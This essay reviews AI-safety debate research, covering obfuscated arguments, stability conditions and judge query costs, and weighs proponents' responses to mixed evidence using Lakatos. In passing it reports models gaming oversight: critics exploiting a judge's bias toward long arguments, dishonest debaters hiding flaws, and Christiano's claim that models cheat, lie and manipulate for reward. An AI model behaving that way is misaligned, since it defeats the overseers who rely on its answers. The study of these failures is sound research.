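In a comment on the online announcement of prover-estimator debate, Barnes wrote that she was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for schemes that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a little misleading, but the 2026 revision keeps it.

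Barnes said she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can avoid being misled by rejecting any argument that might be obfuscated. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post.

She saw two reasons for hope. First, obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because most things the debaters know can be supported by a short, stable argument. She allowed that the honest debaters in her experiments might have found more stable arguments if they had used more independent evidence. Second, someone might design a protocol that can distinguish arguments whose flaws the debaters could find from arguments whose flaws they couldn't.

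Another commenter, apparently Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the 2025 safety case, asked why the result shouldn't change people's views. He suggested that Barnes may already have known that only completeness was at stake, but that most people who had heard of the problem didn't, so the result should matter a lot to them. He also asked whether her real worry was that the proof shows only that a good Bob exists.

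Pfau's point is strong because the protocol does much better than rejecting every long argument. An honest Alice can win with a very large argument if that argument is stable. The debate follows only one path through it. The theorem also gives a precise condition for this to work, which nobody had in 2020.

But Barnes is right about the cases that first made obfuscation a concern. In the 100-step example, Alice earns 0.01 for a true conclusion and 0 for a false one, a difference too small to be of much use. If many important truths have only arguments like that, developers could trust the answers that win but would get few of them.

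### How much does the judge have to check?

A protocol could also fail by requiring too much of a human judge's time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures this with debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For every problem that debate can efficiently decide, this number grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million bits, the judge needs to read around 20.

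The method is much like doubly-efficient debate. Alice writes out a whole computation, and Bob points to a mistake. If the computation has s steps, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million steps. About 20 of these bits encode the number of the step Bob chose, and the other three are Alice's result for that step and the two values it depends on. The judge therefore makes only one small check, and the "20 queries" are not 20 difficult human judgements.

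This is encouraging about how much human time debate needs, but it doesn't help with obfuscation, because the paper, like the 2018 theorem, assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate would still need so little human time if the debaters' computing power were limited.

### A limit on what any new protocol can do

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which Brown-Cohen co-authored, presents a simpler protocol than prover-estimator debate and proves that no protocol could do much better under the same assumptions. This limits how far a better protocol could handle the claims that prover-estimator debate gives up.

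Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks a part at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that part. A person judges the final part.

Suppose a claim is true if most of the published papers on a subject are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks one of the cited papers at random, so he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a lie (1/6 ÷ 2/3). If Alice says that only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper could reverse the conclusion. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

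One debate usually isn't enough to catch a lie. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of success at each of three levels, he catches Alice in one debate out of 64. About 190 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. Checking everything would take far more work, because an argument that splits into 99 parts at each of three levels has nearly a million final claims.

This protocol fixes two weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. Its guarantee applies to each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Bob also has an explicit strategy, so developers don't have to rely on training to find one. He needs to know how the conclusion depends on the parts of the argument, but not which parts are false.

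The stability condition remains, though, and Li and colleagues show why it is hard to remove. If an argument has d levels and each level has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together need about ρ^d human judgements to check it, including those that Bob only predicts. For the 100-step argument, they would have to check at least 90 steps to be right 95% of the time. No set of rules can avoid this if the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask them or predict their answer, one question at a time.

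The cost can be high even for fairly stable arguments. With a ρ of 4, ten levels already require about a million judgements (4¹⁰).

The limit applies to a particular argument, so Alice might still find a more stable one for the same claim. Li and colleagues also suggest that a protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or some known structure in human judgement. The strongest known methods would require analysing human judgement like a computer program, and Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could do this.

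### If an argument is stable, why have a debate?

A judge may be able to check a stable argument without an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, studied computations whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. They designed methods for a single AI to prove such a result to a judge, who checks only a few of the answers. If the result survives errors in a fraction ε of the answers, the most efficient method needs a number of human judgements proportional to 1/ε, however long the computation is.

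Chen and colleagues present this as a way to avoid debate's assumptions that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They also cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) that no such method can work for all computations. If the result depends on every answer being right, the judge has to check every answer. Li and colleagues found much the same obstacle for debate.

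Chen and colleagues think many tasks could be made tolerant of errors by rephrasing each question or asking several people, then taking a majority vote. That would help with occasional human mistakes, but it wouldn't protect the 100-step argument from a liar. If five people judged each step, changing three of the 500 answers, all on the same step, would still reverse the conclusion.

Debate may still be the more flexible method. Li and colleagues point out that the single-AI proofs require the whole computation to be specified at the start, whereas their protocol lets Alice develop her argument as the debate proceeds. But if the guarantees come mostly from stability, a second debater may not help enough to be worth adding, and experiments should test this by comparing debate with a single AI whose work the judge spot-checks.

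### What an experiment would have to show

Guan and Hou's unsuccessful training run with very small models is only weak evidence against the theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't expect developers to copy the 2025 protocol exactly. They recommend giving the debaters different jobs, asking for explicit probabilities and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always faces something close to his best reply. A failed experiment that ignored these recommendations would be weak evidence about the theorem.

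A more direct experiment would measure how often models can find stable arguments for things they know. Pfau suggested asking whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau found it unclear what would count as independent evidence for that. If capable models usually couldn't find stable arguments on such questions despite knowing the answers, the protocols would be of little use for the research judgements that people most want help with.

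### The fifth crux

The fifth crux was whether honest debaters can win with the resources they have. The new protocols have narrowed the problem, but they rely on an assumption to handle what remains. Theorists now have good reason to think honest debaters can win when an argument is stable and not too deep, and Li and colleagues give the honest side a strategy to follow. Honest debaters can't win when an argument depends on every step, unless the debaters know roughly where a flaw would be or someone finds a way around the black-box limit.

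Debate's usefulness therefore depends on how many important truths have stable arguments that AI systems can find. No theorem can settle that, but it is a much clearer question than the one Barnes and Christiano left open in 2020. Critics can now look for a field in which models reliably know the right answers but can rarely support them with a stable argument.

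## Have proponents learned from the mixed evidence or explained it away?

Supporters of debate have responded to each disappointing result with an explanation, a new rule or a new assumption. The stability condition is one of the latest. Such changes could show that supporters are learning from the evidence, or could just protect debate from being refuted. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to tell the difference.

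### Lakatos's standard

In "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes" (1970), Lakatos imagines an astronomer who uses Newton's laws to calculate a planet's path and finds that the planet strays from it. He keeps Newton's laws and proposes that an unseen second planet is pulling the first off course. It would be too small for existing telescopes, so he asks for a bigger one. Three years later the new telescope finds nothing, so he proposes that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet and asks for a satellite to look for the cloud. He could go on like this forever without being logically forced to admit that Newton was wrong.

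Lakatos concluded that a result that conflicts with a theory does not refute it by itself. Scientists protect a few central claims, which he called the hard core, and adjust the assumptions around them. An adjustment is progressive if it makes new predictions and some of them turn out to be true. It is degenerating if it only accounts for the conflicting result, or if its new predictions keep failing.

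Astronomy has examples of both. In 1846, astronomers proposed an unseen planet to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, then found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. They later tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit, but never found the planet they had named Vulcan.

Lakatos later accepted a refinement from his colleague Elie Zahar. If a theorist used a fact to devise an adjustment, that fact can't also count as a successful prediction. So researchers who change the rules of a debate until it works can't count that result as a successful prediction.

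The hard core of debate is the truth advantage. Supporters have protected it in four main ways.

| What went wrong | Explanation or remedy | Who gave it | Did it come before the next test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2022, arguments did not help people who could see the story | Each side had argued only once, without answering the other | Parrish and colleagues, 2022 | Yes, and they ran the test themselves |
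| In 2024, debate helped little when the judge could see everything | The models had not learned to judge or debate well | Google DeepMind's 2024 team, for judges; Julian Michael, for judges and debaters | Yes, by about two years |
| During training, critics won almost every debate | Limit critiques to 150 words or fewer | Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | No, they found it by trial in the same project |
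| Neither debater can find the flaw in a long false argument | Promise honest debaters a win only if their argument is stable | Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, but the one training experiment since then used very small models |

### Were the debates too short?

Parrish and colleagues responded to their first null result almost exactly as Lakatos would have wanted, by testing their explanation for it. That explanation implied that rebuttals would make judges more accurate. They added rebuttals, found no improvement and said so in the title of their paper.

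Michael and colleagues nonetheless suggested again in 2023 that debates had been too short. But four later studies varied the number of turns between debaters at a fixed stage of training, and none found that more turns helped. Rebuttals did help in some of the DeepMind and Arcadia Alignment tests, which put pressure on the judge, so perhaps a reply matters most when someone is optimising against a weak judge. That hypothesis is reasonable, but nobody predicted it in 2022, and it doesn't explain why the arguments failed to help then.

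The later success on the same reading questions probably owed more to hiding the story from the judge and comparing debate with a single adviser. Those changes were progressive by Lakatos's standard because they led to a real prediction. Human debaters had outperformed the single adviser, so capable AI debaters should too, and Khan and colleagues found that they did.

The later experiments succeeded, but they no longer tested whether arguments help people who can see the evidence. A research programme can always improve its record by making narrower claims. Lakatos didn't count a change as progress if it only gave up part of what a theory had claimed. The original failure still has no tested explanation.

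### Did the models need training?

The DeepMind team blamed its weak 2024 results mainly on the judges. Michael, who had led the experiments with student debaters at New York University, called those results "a little bit disappointing" in his October 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He said that research so far had shown models to be poor at debating as well as judging. He expected debate to need a lot of human feedback, and as much investment as companies put into RLHF, before it could compete.

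The claim that models debate badly because nobody has trained them was testable, which makes it more than an excuse. It implied that training should help, but training could instead have taught the models to fool the judge. Experiments had shown that debate could make the supervisor more accurate, and Michael also said he next wanted to see debate training make the models themselves more accurate.

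In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported roughly that result for mathematics. Michael's guess about human feedback was too pessimistic for this task, because a small AI model gave all the verdicts.

The prediction therefore did fairly well, but it doesn't fully explain the failure that prompted it. The 2024 work tested whether a judge assesses a given answer better after a debate than alone. The 2026 experiment tested whether training goes better with a critic, and the researchers write that debate's main benefit "emerges over the course of training". That makes sense for a training method, but it also lets supporters set aside poor results from models not trained to debate, which make up most of the negative evidence.

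Some evidence also suggests that a lack of training was not the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues found clear gains in three pairs of models without training any of them to debate. Those models were more capable than the ones from 2024, and the critic was free to agree with the solution, so either difference might matter more than training. The 2026 DeepMind experiment used an untrained judge, so it didn't test the 2024 team's suggestion that judges needed practice.

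### Is the word limit an excuse?

The team arrived at the limit on critiques by experimenting after a failure. The good results in the same project show that the remedy works where the team developed it, but under Zahar's rule they don't count as a successful prediction.

The explanation for limiting critics' word counts can be tested. According to Kenton and colleagues, critics without a limit won by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. If so, a critic should win more often when it pads its objections with irrelevant sentences, and a judge trained to ignore length should not need the limit. If critics still persuaded such a judge to reject correct answers, the explanation would be wrong and the problem would be more serious than verbosity.

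Lakatos also distrusted fixes that work but have no connection with a programme's central idea, and that complaint applies here. If truth has an advantage in debate, the natural remedy for a spurious objection is to let the other side answer it. Such a reply brought no benefit in preliminary runs with the main judge. A cap on length fixed the training instead, and it limits sound and unsound objections alike.

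The researchers acknowledge this drawback and call for less restrictive ways of balancing the debate. It is too early to call the word limit progressive or degenerating, because it hasn't yet been tested in a new setting.

### Is the stability assumption different?

Stability is an assumption in a theorem, and Lakatos also wrote about how mathematicians repair theorems. His book *Proofs and Refutations* follows a classroom argument about the theorem that, for any polyhedron (a solid shape with flat faces), the number of corners minus edges plus faces equals 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4.

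One pupil responds by redefining "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube doesn't count. Lakatos preferred to look for the step in the proof that the hollow cube breaks. The proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat, which can't be done with a hollow cube. Mathematicians can add the condition that the surface must flatten in this way, and they learn more about why the theorem is true.

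The stability assumption looks like a case of proponents learning from the evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped the step in the 2018 proof that fails against obfuscated arguments, and stated which arguments an honest debater can still win with. Li and colleagues then proved that no protocol could do much better under the same assumptions, which suggests that the stability assumption wasn't just an excuse.

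However, the assumption has not yet been tested. To test it, supporters would first have to predict how often capable models can find stable arguments for what they know. Until someone tests such a prediction, the repair improves the theory but gives no new reason to think that debate will work in practice.

In a one-line summary in their 2025 safety case, Buhl and colleagues say that debate would solve outer alignment (the problem of giving a model the right training goal) if combined with good human input, guarantees about exploration and a "solution to obfuscated arguments". They are candid that debate is only one of four ingredients, but this also means that no single failure could refute their claim, because one of the other three could always have been missing.

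### How Michael and Google DeepMind sum up the evidence

Lakatos's criteria deal with how researchers respond to failures, but how they treat their successes is also informative. In his talk, Michael pointed out a weakness in a result that had favoured debate. Persuasive consultants had misled the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment, but that judge was unusually easy to exploit because it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Michael and two colleagues therefore ran a similar comparison with a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy, and debate still did better.

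Michael also rejected the argument that a truthful AI would solve alignment, although that argument would have made his own research more important. Its reasoning is that you could ask the AI what it ought to do. He replied that a person's instructions may not match what they want, and what they want may not match what they would want after careful thought. A judge who checks whether a model followed its instructions can't detect either mismatch, so even a perfect version of debate would leave much of alignment unsolved.

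He was less careful about what would count as failure. He expected debate training to be "doable", but perhaps only with resources that few organisations have. That may well be true, but a supporter could then blame a university team's null result on its budget. Anyone who makes this argument should say how large an experiment must be for a null result to count.

Kenton and colleagues call their 2026 results "a positive update on the feasibility of debate". Some increase in confidence is justified, because the experiment could have gone badly and the early runs did. But the increase should be modest, because the evidence comes from one kind of problem and one family of models, under a rule that the researchers introduced after a failure. The abstract mentions this danger in the same sentence as the positive result. The paper's review of earlier work also covers the null and mixed results,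 including DeepMind's own.

Their boldest claim is that debate is more likely than other remedies to keep working as models improve, because the model in training also helps the judge. The alternatives they mention are updating the reward model during training and limiting how far training can change the model. Lakatos thought scientists should judge a research programme against its rivals, so comparing debate directly with these two alternatives would be a better test than comparing it again with an unaided judge.

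### Irving and the bigger telescope

Geoffrey Irving gave a much gloomier summary in an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. By then he was chief scientist of Resolution, a new organisation he had co-founded to study how to align superintelligence. He said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem," and admitted that he hadn't fully understood the problem until a couple of years earlier.

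Irving went further and said that nobody can currently prove, even in a simplified setting, that scalable oversight would work, even though he co-authored the 2025 stability theorem. He presumably doesn't count the theorem as such a proof because its guarantee is limited to stable arguments. Barnes had said something similar about the theorem.

His point that current models can't sustain a long debate is harder to assess. He said a superintelligent model wouldn't have this problem, so "we're not in the right regime yet". Like Lakatos's astronomer, who needs a bigger telescope, he needs a stronger model to test his claim. The limitation may be real, but a supporter could use it to dismiss any bad result from today's models.

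Irving argues that AI companies shouldn't feel reassured when their experiments don't run into obfuscated arguments. By the same reasoning, DeepMind's success with short debates is weak evidence about long ones. He mostly uses this reasoning to discount good results, whereas someone protecting a favourite theory would be expected to discount the bad ones.

Irving has long been sceptical of encouraging results from weaker models. Around 2018 or 2019, he and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, disagreed about whether a model trained to behave well would keep behaving well as it became more capable. Irving gave the example of Sparrow, a chatbot he later worked on at DeepMind. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems.

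Waiting for better models is still risky. Irving thinks superintelligence will most likely arrive in two to three years. If debate can be tested properly only on models that argue well for dozens of turns, the test may come shortly before people need to rely on the result. Supporters should also define the "right regime" before they see the results. They could say, for example, that two models must be able to exchange 20 arguments on a question without losing accuracy. Otherwise they can reply that the debates were too short, the explanation that failed in 2022.

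Researchers may also be able to gather some of the decisive evidence now, because people can already sustain long arguments. They could ask one group of experts to write arguments with hidden flaws and another to find the flaws. Irving suggests using mathematical models and small experiments that deliberately create an obstacle expected with superhuman AI. He hopes these will identify one algorithm that overcomes the obstacle and another that doesn't. If larger models then confirmed the difference, it would be the kind of success Lakatos asked for.

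### Why Irving still thinks an opponent can help

Irving illustrates the value of an opponent with a story about Lyndon Johnson. As majority leader of the US Senate, Johnson could choose when to call a vote, so he watched senators come and go and called it when his side had a majority present. Irving thinks an equally skilled opponent could have exposed the trick and had the rule changed. He makes the same point about Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted bills containing clauses that gave him power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills.

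Both tricks are easy to understand once someone points them out, and an opponent is most useful against such tricks. An obfuscated argument is more like a bill with a harmful clause that neither Moses nor his rival can find. The analogy supports the truth advantage in ordinary disputes, but not in the case that Irving says is unsolved.

He has also stopped relying on any single method. Scalable oversight is one of six areas in Resolution's initial plan, alongside learning theory, complexity theory, agent foundations, philosophy and the study of models' "personas", the patterns of character they pick up in training. If he had to bet, he would choose some combination of scalable oversight, personas and a better understanding of how models learn. He still thinks debate is worth studying, but his work on other methods fits the mixed evidence.

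### Yudkowsky's objection

The same month, Irving debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of mainstream plans for AI safety, at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they began by taking turns stating beliefs and raising a hand to show how strongly they disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected superalignment, the alignment of superintelligent AI, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

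Yudkowsky's claim is about both what is technically possible and what institutions can manage, so another successful debate experiment wouldn't refute it. A technically sound oversight method could still fail because a company applied it badly or dropped it to save money.

Despite disagreeing with Yudkowsky, Irving told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down AI development is now, partly because the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He said that during a temporary pause developers might be able to use a method that was two to ten times slower, but that this is hard to do in a race. He and Yudkowsky both doubt that the usual way of building AI leaves enough room for safety.

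### Is this the right standard for safety?

Lakatos wanted to know which theories are worth working on, but a developer has to decide whether a method is safe to rely on. Physicists who keep working on a bad theory for 20 years waste time and money. Irving says that researchers in most fields can try something, fail and try again, but alignment researchers may not get a second attempt once models are superintelligent.

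Lakatos also set no deadline for abandoning a degenerating programme. He thought it could be rational to stay with one, because it can recover. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a time limit, no one can use this standard to decide when to stop. The lack of a deadline matters more in AI safety than in astronomy, because AI systems may become dangerous before researchers have decided whether debate works.

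A method can also make excellent progress and still be unfit for use. Suppose supporters predict that each new version of debate will halve the share of harmful actions that get past the judge, and the share falls from 40% to 20% to 10%. That would be an excellent record by Lakatos's standards, but a system that attempted 100 harmful actions would still get about ten past the judge.

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, holds AI safety in general to the stricter standard. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, increasingly by cheating, lying or manipulating people. Penalising this sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. He thinks none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet.

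Lakatos's standard is still a useful minimum for safety. If every success came from a rule that researchers had added after the last failure, a developer would have no reason to expect the current rules to work on the next model. Trust would be unreasonable without successful predictions on new tasks, though those alone wouldn't justify it.

In a later essay, Lakatos wrote that it can be rational to pursue a risky programme as long as its supporters don't hide its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. The proponents of debate do well by that standard. They have published their null results, reported that judge hacking is the likely default and admitted that their hardest problem is unsolved. They have also learned a good deal about which versions of debate fail, but have been much less willing to say which failures, or how many, would persuade them to stop.
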